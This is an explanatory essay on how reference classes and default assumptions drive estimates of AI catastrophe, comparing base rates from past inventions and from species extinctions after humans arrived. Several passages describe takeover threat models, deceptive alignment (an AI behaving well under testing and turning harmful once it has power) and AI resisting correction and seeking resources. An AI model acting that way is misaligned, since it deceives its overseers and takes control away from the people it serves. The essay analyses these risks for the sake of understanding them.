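# How reference classes and default assumptions shape estimates of AI catastrophe

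## What goes into a probability of AI catastrophe

A probability of AI catastrophe, or p(doom), is one person's estimate of the chance that artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Published estimates range from well under 1% to above 99%. No such disaster has happened, so anyone making an estimate has to decide which past cases AI resembles and which outcome to assume unless shown otherwise. Those two decisions can change the estimate by a factor of a hundred before any evidence about AI is considered.

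Researchers had exchanged such estimates for years before Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, set off a public argument by resigning on September 8, 2026. Coxon accused Anthropic and its rival OpenAI of gambling with people's lives in a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to act in line with human goals), replied that the fear was sincere. Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans, and "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*). Hubinger thought the risk from existing models was low. The figure referred to systems that nobody had yet built and for which, Hubinger added, Anthropic had no alignment plan.

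The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* reported that the reaction to the warning spread through Silicon Valley, Wall Street and Washington and threatened to complicate Anthropic's plans to go public. In Britain, former Treasury minister Darren Jones called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence.

Other people questioned where the 10% came from. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, complained that the public hears an expert estimate when a safety researcher states a percentage, though no field has a track record of predicting extinction by AI. Epidemiologists arguing about COVID at least had earlier outbreaks to study. The data journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, considered the number a hunch expressed as a percentage and contrasted it with the odds of dying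 in a plane crash, which rest on a century of aviation records. The economist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, raised a different concern. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who made forecasting a measurable skill, did it by having people name a definite outcome and a deadline, then waiting to see what happened. Harford pointed out that waiting is not a satisfactory way to test a forecast that everyone will die.

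Even people who give high probabilities of AI catastrophe concede that their numbers are largely guesswork. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, recently put the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reports that Hinton called all such figures wild guesses and gut feeling in the same interview.

So the critics are right that Hubinger's post offered no dataset or model for its number. That is less decisive than it seems, because people often reason with probabilities for one-off events, and Gold accepts that doing so can help them compare and revise their beliefs. The important questions are how such a number works and which part of it comes from evidence.

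### Credences and Bayes' rule

A probability of AI catastrophe is a credence, a measure of how strongly someone believes a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives two core norms for credences. The first is that credences in rival possibilities must not be negative and must sum to 1. The second is that when new evidence arrives, a person should drop their credence in the possibilities it rules out to zero and scale up the rest by a common factor. This preserves ratios, so someone who thought one surviving possibility twice as likely as another still does.

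The arithmetic is easiest in odds, which set the probability that a claim is true against the probability that it is false. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. In the form that LessWrong's *Bayes' rule* puts into words,

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds a person gave a claim before considering a piece of evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds they give it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

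Suppose Ana and Ben both read that an AI system deceived its overseers in a test. They agree that this result is ten times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that is not. Before reading it, Ana put the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% and Ben put it at 10%.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.1% | 10% |
| Prior odds | 1 : 999 | 1 : 9 |
| Likelihood ratio | 10 | 10 |
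| Posterior odds | 10 : 999 | 10 : 9 |
| Posterior probability | about 1% | about 53% |

Ana and Ben agree about the evidence, and neither has made a mistake. Yet Ben now thinks catastrophe is more likely than not, while Ana still thinks it is a remote chance. Ben's odds were 111 times Ana's at the start and still are, and the same test result moved him much further. *Notes to Bayes' Theorem* (Joyce 2003) makes the general point that when two people share their likelihood ratios, the shifts in their odds differ by exactly the ratio of their prior odds.

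More evidence would bring Ana and Ben closer to agreement. After three further independent results of the same strength, Ana would be at about 91% and Ben at 99.9%. Weather forecasters get corrections like that every day. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two academics who write about the limits of AI, doubt that forecasters of extinction ever will. They suspect that these forecasts mostly reflect the priors people brought with them. They point to a months-long tournament in 2022 in which AI experts gave far higher figures than generalist forecasters with strong records. Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid them for persuading one another.

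Bayesians disagree about where a prior should come from. Subjective Bayesians allow any prior that obeys the rules of probability, so Ana's 0.1% and Ben's 10% are equally permissible. Objective Bayesians also require a prior to be free from bias, usually by applying the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when nothing favours one over another. The result then depends on how the possibilities are listed. If the list is "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", p(doom) starts at 50%, but if it is "extinction", "permanent loss of control" and "neither", p(doom) starts at 67%. Most working forecasters instead look for a record of similar cases.

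### The reference class problem

Taking the outside view means forecasting from how often an outcome occurred in similar cases, rather than from the details of the case at hand. The similar cases are the reference class, and the share of them in which the outcome occurred is the base rate.

Car insurance gives an everyday example of the reference class problem. To price one driver's risk, an insurer looks up how often similar drivers crashed, but drivers can be similar in different ways. Suppose (the figures are invented) that in a given year 4% of drivers in a town have an accident, as do 9% of drivers under 21 and 3% of people who own a certain model of hatchback. A nineteen-year-old in the town who owns that model belongs to all three classes. All three rates may be accurate, but nothing about the driver settles which one is the driver's own.

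The English logician John Venn described the reference class problem in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Any individual has an indefinite number of properties and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. Hans Reichenbach, who wrote on the problem in the 1940s and held that probabilities are frequencies, proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This rule helps an insurer with millions of customers, but it doesn't determine which class to use when two classes overlap, neither contains the other, and there are no statistics on the overlap. For example, an insurer might have accident rates for young drivers and for hatchback owners, but not for young hatchback owners. Narrowing the class as far as possible leaves only the individual driver, whose accident record is blank.

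Philosophers long treated the reference class problem as a difficulty for frequentists like Reichenbach. If a probability is a frequency in a class, it depends on which class is chosen, and one way to avoid this is to say that probabilities are credences. But Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that versions of every major account of probability face the problem in some form, including the account on which probabilities are degrees of belief. A subjective Bayesian can avoid it by permitting any coherent credence, but then the theory no longer explains why anyone should let probabilities guide their actions. If the theory requires credences to be constrained by something in the world, such as an observed frequency, the person has to say which frequency.

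Hájek then separated a metaphysical problem from an epistemological one. The metaphysical problem is what the driver's one true probability of an accident could be, given that each class yields a different number. Hájek thought this problem disappears once people accept that probability is always relative to a condition. There is a probability of an accident given that the driver is under 21 and another given the hatchback, but none independent of any condition. The epistemological problem is which of these conditional probabilities to rely on when setting a premium, and Hájek conceded that it remains. Doctors face this problem with every patient. In *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case*, Devanesan (2023) replied to a proposal that medicine should treat a patient's probabilities as credences. Devanesan argued that this relabelling does not help, because the doctor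 still has to decide which objective considerations should constrain the credence.

Narayanan and Kapoor guess that the choice of past data might shift an estimate of a driver's accident risk by about 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. The insurer also learns at the end of the year whether its premiums were right. Political events are harder to estimate. Tetlock's example is the possibility, in 2015, that Greece would leave the euro. No country had ever done that, but a forecaster could classify it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement, or a forced currency conversion, and each of these has some past cases to consult.

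AI catastrophe is much harder to place in a reference class. Any class made up only of AI systems has a base rate of zero so far, and so does any class of events that would have left nobody alive to count them. A zero in a short record is weak evidence of safety, just as a week on sale without a crash doesn't show that a new car model is crash-proof. To get a usable number, forecasters must widen the class to include things other than AI, and the possible classes suggest very different estimates. Powerful new technologies have never caused human extinction, species that met a more capable competitor often fared badly, and prophecies of the end of the world have all failed. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that no class is close enough to support a number, but many forecasters still choose a class or average several.

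An unprecedented event can still have a significant probability. Astronomers estimate the chance of a civilisation-ending asteroid by counting thousands of small impacts and extrapolating to large ones. A new project involving Tetlock, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, takes a similar approach to AI. It forecasts losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population, and Harford hopes that observing the smaller disasters will help people estimate the risk of larger ones. It might, but the asteroid estimate relies on physics, and nobody knows of a comparable law linking an AI accident that costs a billion pounds to one that kills a billion people. Until somebody finds one, extrapolating from small AI disasters to large ones requires a judgment about how similar they are.

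### Which catastrophe, and by when

Published estimates vary partly because people are answering different questions. Scribner notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. In a takeover, AI systems seize power over society, and people may or may not survive. Permanent disempowerment means that humans live on but never regain a say in their future, whether they lost it in a takeover or handed it over gradually. Extinction could also happen without a takeover, for instance if a few people used AI to design a pathogen. One person can consistently assign a different probability to each of these outcomes.

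Reports easily confuse these outcomes. Scribner gives the 10% to 25% estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as the chance of a catastrophic outcome, while Shendruk lists the same figure as his p(doom), which Shendruk defines as the chance of extinction. Reports can also change the timeframe. Shendruk restates Hubinger's "within the next decade" as "by 2030", which is about four years away. If the risk were the same every year, 10% over ten years would be only about 4% over four. The mathematician Timothy Gowers is more careful in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). He says at the outset that he means extinction by AI, and mentions in passing that a 30% chance within five years is not an extreme view in some circles.

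Once the outcome and period are specified, readers can tell a real disagreement from a difference in definitions. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook forecasts put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people by 2050 at under 5%. Hubinger puts the chance of AI killing everyone by 2036 at above 10%. If AI kills everyone by 2036, it will also have killed a billion people by 2050, so the forecasters must put Hubinger's outcome below 5% too, and differing definitions can't explain the gap.

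### Reasons for belief and reasons for caution

Ana and Ben could defend their starting points with two kinds of reasons. Epistemic grounds bear on whether a claim is true. They include evidence, how well a comparison fits the case, and a record of successful prediction. Non-epistemic values are moral, political or practical concerns, such as how bad it would be to overestimate or underestimate the risk.

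Philosophers distinguish practical reasons for holding a credence from reasons to do with truth, even when they defend the rules of probability. In one well-known defence, a person is 75% confident of rain and 30% confident of no rain. That person will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it does not, and so will lose $5 whatever the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a standing complaint that losing money is only a practical reason to change one's credences. Some Bayesians have therefore defended the same rules on grounds of accuracy, arguing that for any set of credences that breaks them, the person could have held another set that is closer to the truth whatever happens.

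People can openly choose a reference class based on their values. In 2011 the European Union's highest court ruled that insurers could no longer charge men and women different premiums. Sex helps predict accidents, but the court was concerned with equal treatment. Insurers that comply give up some accuracy for fairness, and they can estimate how much from claims data.

No insurance claims data exist for AI catastrophe, so a person's values could determine which reference class they choose without anyone noticing, even that person. In textbook reasoning about decisions, people estimate the probability first and then multiply it by the size of the loss, so the stakes do not affect the probability. Gowers reasons this way in remarking that cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation. But Gowers also admits to having put off studying the subject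 for fear that the conclusion would bring moral duties.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case also combines evidence with a political principle, that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This principle is a reason to put the burden of proof, the duty to produce the evidence that would overturn a presumption, on those who warn of disaster. Someone who thinks a missed warning is far worse than a false alarm could, for a moral reason, put the burden on AI developers instead. Either may be a good reason for a policy, but neither should change an estimate of how likely catastrophe is.

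People who defend a p(doom) usually present their reference classes and default assumptions as following directly from the historical record. If that is right, better arguments about which ones fit AI and predict well should eventually narrow the range of estimates. But people's views about which mistake would be worse may already have influenced their choice of class or default. The probability they use to decide how cautious to be would then partly reflect how cautious they already were.

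## Past technologies as the comparison

AI is a technology, so earlier technologies are the obvious comparison. People feared many of them, and a few of the fears were about the end of the world. In 1945, before the first atomic bomb test, physicists at Los Alamos checked whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere and found a satisfactory margin of safety. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a conference talk, recounts this and adds that the physicists were evidently right, since the audience was alive to hear about it. Similarly, the general argument is that AI probably won't end humanity because people have feared many inventions and none has done so.

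The lack of catastrophes from past technologies is informative about AI only if AI resembles those technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor have made the fullest case that it does.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, and they think people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They call this their median outcome and give no probabilities for it.

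Their case depends on the long gap between an invention and its effects. A laboratory develops a method, companies build products with it, and people slowly rearrange their work around the products. Electric generators were common for nearly forty years before they showed up in productivity statistics, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories. The gap is even longer where mistakes are dangerous. One AI tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One clue it had learned to use was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Failures like that make hospitals and regulators slow to trust new systems.

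If this is how AI spreads, people get many chances to catch a dangerous system. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips seizes the world's resources to do it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody would give such a system control of anything important until it had proved itself on lesser tasks. If a robot sent to buy paperclips stole them instead, they say, its owners would send it for repair the same day. They also expect regulators to cope with companies that cut corners on safety, as regulators eventually did with steamboats, mines, meatpacking and aviation.

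Narayanan and Kapoor use this history to predict how AI will spread and how institutions will respond. They don't derive a p(doom) from it, having argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no past cases are similar enough to support one. Deriving a probability from the same history requires counting inventions.

### Estimating the chance of something that has never happened

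Suppose every threatening invention has the same unknown probability *p* of causing human extinction, and *n* of them have arrived without causing it. The observed frequency of zero is a poor estimate of *p* when the record is short, so a Bayesian starts with a probability distribution over the possible values of *p*.

The usual choice is a beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*), whose density is proportional to *p*^(*a*−1) × (1−*p*)^(*b*−1). If the outcomes are independent, the probability of *n* safe inventions in a row is (1−*p*)^*n*. Multiplying the two gives a new beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*+*n*). Its mean is the estimated chance that the next invention causes extinction:

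*a* / (*a* + *b* + *n*)

The numbers *a* and *b* behave like imaginary past cases, *a* extinctions and *b* safe inventions, added to the real ones. The Jeffreys prior sets both to 0.5, which gives a chance of extinction of 0.5/(*n*+1). Laplace's rule of succession sets both to 1, which gives 1/(*n*+2). Before any inventions, when *n* is 0, both give 50%.

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Zach Freitas-Groff applied the Jeffreys prior to Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions. Freitas-Groff counted the inventions for which it seemed possible to tell a story ending in something like extinction, first singly and then by category, treating an invention and the one that made it obsolete as a single case. For a third count, Freitas-Groff calculated the share of today's emerging technologies that come with plausible claims of extinction risk, and used it to estimate how many past inventions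 would have seemed equally threatening.

The table gives the resulting estimates of the probability of extinction within fifty years of a threatening invention. The counts come from working backwards through the formula, and the Laplace column applies Laplace's rule to the same counts. The last column gives the risk per invention, 1 − 0.01^(1/*n*), at which there would have been only a 1% chance of *n* inventions causing no extinction.

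| How inventions are counted | *n* | Jeffreys prior | Laplace's rule | Risk at which the record had a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singly | 81 | 0.61% | 1.2% | 5.5% |
| By category | 9 | 5.0% | 9.1% | 40% |
| From the share of threatening technologies today | about 7 | 6.3% | 11% | 49% |

All of these figures imply that AI probably won't cause extinction, as the argument from past technologies concludes. But a risk of 6% or 11% is hardly reassuring. If every threatening invention had carried a 10% risk of extinction, the chance of surviving seven of them would be 48%, and the chance of surviving 81 would be about 1 in 5,000. Whether history is evidence against a risk of that size therefore depends on which inventions someone classifies as threatening.

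The estimate depends heavily on the probability at which the prior starts. Swapping the Jeffreys prior for Laplace's rule never more than doubles the estimate, but only because both start at 50%. Someone who starts at 1%, with Beta(0.01, 0.99), gets 0.012% after 81 safe inventions, a fiftieth of the Jeffreys figure. The gap would still be fiftyfold after 81,000, because with no extinctions in the record, the numerator comes entirely from the prior, and more safe inventions shrink both estimates in the same proportion.

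Freitas-Groff acknowledges that these estimates depend heavily on the prior and suggests treating them as upper bounds, partly because they ignore humanity's survival over hundreds of thousands of years. The method is more reliable for estimating the chance that a major invention transforms the world, because some inventions have done so, and counting those cases makes the prior matter less. Even then, the fifty-year estimates range from about 1% to 18%, depending on which inventions are in the class.

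### Which inventions belong in the class

It is easy to add inventions to the list, and a longer list makes AI look safer. With a thousand inventions of every kind, the Jeffreys estimate falls to 0.05%. But many of the additions would be things like the corkscrew, whose harmlessness is no evidence that AI is safe. That is a good reason to include only inventions that once looked dangerous.

The estimate also depends on whose judgment of danger counts. Freitas-Groff included a technology if a person today can imagine it causing a catastrophe. A stricter test would include only inventions whose developers seriously considered that the invention might kill everyone, as the Los Alamos physicists did. Those cases are arguably the closest match to AI, given what researchers like Hubinger say about it, but there might be only a handful of them. With three cases, the Jeffreys estimate is 12.5% and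 Laplace's is 20%.

Nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens are hard to score in a list of past technologies because they could still cause a catastrophe. Nuclear weapons still exist and the tools for altering pathogens keep improving, so their record so far is provisional, even if a fifty-year window would have counted nuclear weapons as safe in 1995. Removing both cases from a list of seven raises the Jeffreys estimate from 6.3% to 8.3%, while removing them from a list of 81 barely changes it.

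Narayanan and Kapoor set nuclear weapons aside for a different reason. They exclude military AI from their analysis, and they consider nuclear power a better comparison for accidents with civilian AI. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations. The harm from a reactor accident falls mainly on the country that runs the reactor, and public backlash held the industry back. This reasoning is relevant because it concerns how the harm comes about. It also commits them to the view that harm from AI would stay local, which is much of what people who fear extinction dispute.

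In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor write that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. These controls were at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, and they point out that AI has no such physical bottleneck. They use this to argue against trying to restrict AI in the same way. It also makes humanity's survival of the nuclear age a less reassuring precedent, because humanity survived with controls that may not be available for AI.

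### A record that only survivors can read

However dangerous past inventions were, people looking back will always find that none of them caused extinction, because nobody would have survived to look back if one had. This is an observation selection effect, in which the conditions needed for anyone to observe the evidence partly determine the evidence.

How strongly humanity's survival of past technologies counts as evidence of low risk depends on how one describes that evidence. Suppose one hypothesis says that threatening inventions each carry a 10% risk of extinction, and another says 0.1%. The probability that humanity survives seven of them is 48% on the first hypothesis and 99% on the second, so its survival roughly halves the odds of the first. But if the evidence is that people who are alive to check find that humanity survived, its probability is 100% on both hypotheses and the odds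 don't change.

Philosophers disagree about how strongly humanity's survival supports the view that past inventions were safe. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of expert marksmen and survives because they all miss. The prisoner could not have observed any other outcome, but should still suspect that they missed on purpose. By the same reasoning, humanity's survival is some evidence that inventions have been fairly safe. That evidence looks weaker if there have been many civilisations, because some would survive by luck even if inventions were very dangerous. Historians in each of those civilisations would find no record of an invention destroying it.

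The dispute hardly matters for a short list, because ignoring all seven survivals changes the odds by a factor of only about two. For the list of 81, the factor is about 4,700, so the selection effect most weakens the argument from the longer list, which had looked the most reassuring.

The selection effect doesn't hide smaller disasters, since an invention that killed a tenth of humanity would leave survivors to record it. If new technologies often came close to killing everyone, some should have killed a large fraction of the world's population within a few years. None has, which is evidence of safety. Near misses are also visible, and they are evidence of danger. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm. Counting nuclear weapons as one safe invention leaves out such episodes.

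Small AI disasters may be a poor guide to large ones. Freitas-Groff tried fitting curves to deaths in a database of AI incidents, but there were too few cases and none of the curves passed a test of fit. A large disaster might also come with few warnings, because an AI system could behave well under testing and turn harmful only once it has enough power, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that developers already test for and can study by examining a system's internals. If they are wrong, the risk could be serious even if there have been few incidents so far.

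### What the comparison takes for granted

Classing AI with past technologies also means assuming that change will be continuous, that institutions will adapt, and that AI calls for no exceptional caution. Evidence supports parts of this view. Electricity spread slowly, and safety regulation improved many industries. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. These figures are more than two years old, and they bear on how fast AI changes the economy more than on whether anyone can control it.

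Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they are assuming AI is similar enough to past technologies for the old patterns to hold "in the absence of specific evidence to the contrary." In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they call their view a historically grounded default and describe it as a prescription as much as a prediction.

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems and each generation speeds up the next, could provide evidence against the comparison with past technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor thought in 2025 that the field was far from achieving this. They argued that even a self-improving system would run into external limits, such as regulation and how quickly organisations change, but conceded that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happened. By July 2026, Narayanan was telling a machine-learning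 conference, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, to take recursive self-improvement seriously. He said the framework was correct unless and until some such discontinuity arrived.

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes the view, common among people who work on AI safety, that AI will automate most AI research within a few years and quickly lead to superintelligence, which would then transform the world without taking decades as electricity did. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that there are strict speed limits on its progress. The history of ordinary technologies can't settle this dispute, because the dispute is about whether AI will remain an ordinary technology.

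Slow adoption also offers little protection against deliberate misuse. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted the slow-change argument for jobs but not for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed in their reply that an attacker needn't wait for organisations to change how they work. On misuse, they rely instead on the precedent of tools that find software flaws far faster than any person. These tools have been freely available for years, and defenders came to benefit from them. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the early internet was rougher, with teenagers able to take down major websites. These cases are evidence about computer security, and extending them to pathogens requires a further assumption.

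Narayanan and Kapoor make another presumption when they call catastrophic misalignment, in which AI pursues goals its makers never intended, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. But a speculative risk in this sense can have any probability. Astronomers took the 2% chance seriously before those measurements, and calling misalignment speculative is not by itself a reason to give it a lower probability.

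The record of past technologies also does not show that exceptional caution is unnecessary, because the outcomes reflect whatever precautions people took. Nuclear weapons, for example, were subject to treaties and inspections. Encryption better supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. The American government restricted it for fear of helping criminals, then relaxed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce. They conclude that restrictions imposed before any harm has appeared need a stronger justification. This is a judgment about the drawbacks of restriction rather than about how dangerous AI is.

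The most fundamental objection to the comparison is that no earlier invention had aims of its own. As Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) summarise the argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, it is hard to specify exactly what an AI system should do, and a capable system with almost any goal has reason to keep itself running, acquire resources and resist correction. Steamboat boilers exploded, but they did not resist repair. People who find this difference decisive tend to compare AI instead with the arrival of humans and what it did to other animals.

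## Species displaced by a more capable one

Gorillas are stronger than people, but their survival depends on how much forest people clear and whether people stop poachers. The gorilla argument is that people control what happens to gorillas because people are more intelligent, so if people build machines more intelligent than themselves, the machines will control what happens to people.

In 1951 the computing pioneer Alan Turing told an audience in Manchester to expect machines to take control eventually. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared humanity's position under such machines to that of gorillas under humanity, but added that people have the advantage of making the first move. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* quotes a 2015 talk in which Bostrom asked why chimpanzees and Neanderthals had never switched humanity off. He answered that humans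 anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent machine would do so far better.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell named this the gorilla problem in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) attributes the danger to the difficulty of specifying goals. A capable enough machine would pursue a fixed objective at the expense of whatever its designers left out, even if it were neither conscious nor hostile.

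In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). In Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares said that if AI systems use the world's resources for their own ends and don't care about people, "we tend to die as a side effect."

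Bostrom compares humans living with superintelligent machines to gorillas living with humans. Gorillas are endangered but alive, so the comparison, taken literally, implies that humans would be permanently disempowered but survive at the machines' discretion. Estimating the probability of extinction from the animal record requires counting the species that humans wiped out.

### Half the large animals, divided by eight

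Freitas-Groff did this count and gave the resulting reference class more weight than any other, including past technologies. The count starts from a published estimate that about 50% of large-animal species died out after humans arrived, between roughly 38,000 and 2,000 BCE. If AI will affect humans as humans affected those animals, and humans are a typical large animal, the chance of human extinction is 50%.

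Freitas-Groff didn't stop there, because humans are not the only intelligent species. There are eight living species of great ape, including humans, and Freitas-Groff knew of no extinctions caused by the other seven. On average, then, the arrival of a great ape species eliminated 50% ÷ 8 = 6.25% of large-animal species. Averaging over some 450 primate species instead gives 0.11%. The formula is

estimated risk = share of species lost ÷ number of comparable newcomers

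Freitas-Groff repeated the division for other measures of loss. The figures for genera, which are groups of closely related species, use four great ape genera and 72 primate genera as divisors.

| What died out, or may die out | Humans only | Average great ape | Average primate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-animal species | 50% | 6.25% | 0.11% |
| Large-animal genera | 67% | 17% | 0.93% |
| Large and medium-sized mammal species | 34% | 4.3% | 0.08% |
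| All mammal species, projected over the next 100 years | 16% | 2.0% | 0.04% |

Each row uses the same extinctions throughout and varies only what AI is compared to. In the first row, that choice changes the estimate by a factor of 450. Dividing by eight amounts to assuming a one-in-eight chance that AI affects humans as humans affected large animals, and no chance that it wipes humans out otherwise. Someone who thinks superhuman AI is much more like a human than like an orangutan should use a higher chance. One in two, for example, raises the estimate to 25%.

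The number of ape species is no guide to what that chance should be. Biologists recognised seven species of great ape until 2017, when they classified a small population of orangutans in Sumatra as an eighth. By this method, that change lowers the estimate of AI risk from 7.1% to 6.25%.

Freitas-Groff also considered invasive mammals, reasoning that a newcomer with abilities the local animals have never faced may be dangerous even if it isn't smarter than they are. In data on island birds, each mammal predator introduced to an island appeared to raise a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points. Introduced herbivores had no measured effect.

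These figures still don't specify a time period, and the large animals died out over tens of thousands of years. If AI acts at the pace of a biological species, the estimates based on humans fall to about zero for the first fifty years. The alternative is to measure time in computation. Freitas-Groff estimated how much computing all human brains had done by the time of the extinctions, then used a forecast of computer growth to find the chance that computing would increase by that much within ten years of superhuman AI. That chance was about 25%, which reduces the 6.25% risk to 1.5% over ten years. Over fifty years, the same method gives the full 6.25%.

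Freitas-Groff gives weight to both assumptions about speed. The fifty-year estimates for the whole class run from 0 to 67%, with a weighted arithmetic mean of 6.7% and a weighted geometric mean of 0.5%. Even with the same species comparison and the same weights, the choice of average can change the estimate thirteenfold.

### What killed the animals

The 50% figure measures human impact only if humans caused the losses. A forum post by kpurens, *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity*, argues that they did. Extinctions followed the arrival of people in Australia, the Americas and the Polynesian islands, and American animals had survived earlier climate changes without major losses. Africa, where large animals had evolved alongside humans, lost relatively few of them.

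Palaeontologists still disagree about how much of the loss to attribute to people. The evidence that humans were responsible is strongest on islands such as New Zealand, where the giant flightless moa disappeared within a few centuries of human settlement. It is also strong worldwide, because extinctions happened at different times in different places and tend to match human arrival better than changes in climate. The North American extinctions are harder to attribute, since people spread across the continent as the last ice age was ending, and some researchers give climate the larger role there. This uncertainty affects the estimate less than the choice of denominator does. If humans caused only half of the losses, the great ape estimate would fall from 6.25% to about 3%, whereas switching from great apes to primates divides it by 56.

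The comparison also depends on whether AI could cause extinction in the ways that species do. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues wrote that one species drives another extinct by competing for resources, hunting it, or altering its environment. They argued that none of these applied to AI at the time, because people supply its electricity and chips, it can't physically hunt anyone, and people decide how many data centres to build. They thought mutual dependence was more likely than competition, since a superintelligent AI would presumably see that it needed people.

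That reply depends on AI continuing to need human labour. Richards and colleagues concede that an AI might decide to kill people if machines ran everything from mining to chip-making and power generation, but they expect full automation to take a long time and give people many opportunities to intervene. Their argument is therefore strongest against an early catastrophe and much less reassuring once people have automated the supply chain.

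Defenders of the comparison answer that the biological details don't matter. Freitas-Groff treats disease, predation and over-harvesting as examples of a species expanding and using its surroundings "without regard to neighboring species." An AI that covered farmland with solar panels could starve people without hunting them. Indifference reasonably explains why humans were so destructive, but the evidence from island birds suggests that the explanation is incomplete. Introduced herbivores also eat without regard for the birds, yet they did not measurably increase the birds' risk. Indifference seems to be most dangerous when the newcomer uses resources on a vast scale or directly destroys what its neighbours need.

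A commenter replying to Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* guesses that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. An AI growing as fast as possible could still wreck the human habitat, but keeping the Earth livable might delay it by only about a month. If these estimates are right, even a slight preference for keeping people alive could be enough to save them. The commenter still thinks an AI takeover would have roughly a 50% chance of killing billions.

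Humans protect some species, and Gowers remarks that the nicer people are to animals, the easier it is to hope, perhaps unrealistically, that AI will be nice to people. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this hope in *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, part of their book's online supplement. They point out that people try to save pandas but neglect giant earwigs, and that an AI with an urge to preserve humanity might preserve an altered version of it. They mainly expect AI to have strange desires of its own, unlike a conservationist's concern for nature. But if AI's motives will be that unlike human ones, then human cruelty to animals is also a poor guide to how AI will behave. The case for danger then has to rest on their arguments about AI's goals, with little support from how humans have treated animals.

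### Whether intelligence was the cause

The gorilla argument also assumes that humans are in charge because of their intelligence. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) objects that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled their fate. AI Impacts makes the same point about elephants and moths. If greater intelligence generally brought dominance, there should be many examples among animals, but humans seem to be the only one. The forum essay *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* calls this a sample size of one.

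Less intelligent organisms have also caused mass extinctions. Richards and colleagues cite the spread of plants in the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago. The resulting changes to the atmosphere are thought to have helped wipe out three-quarters of all species, many of them probably more intelligent than plants.

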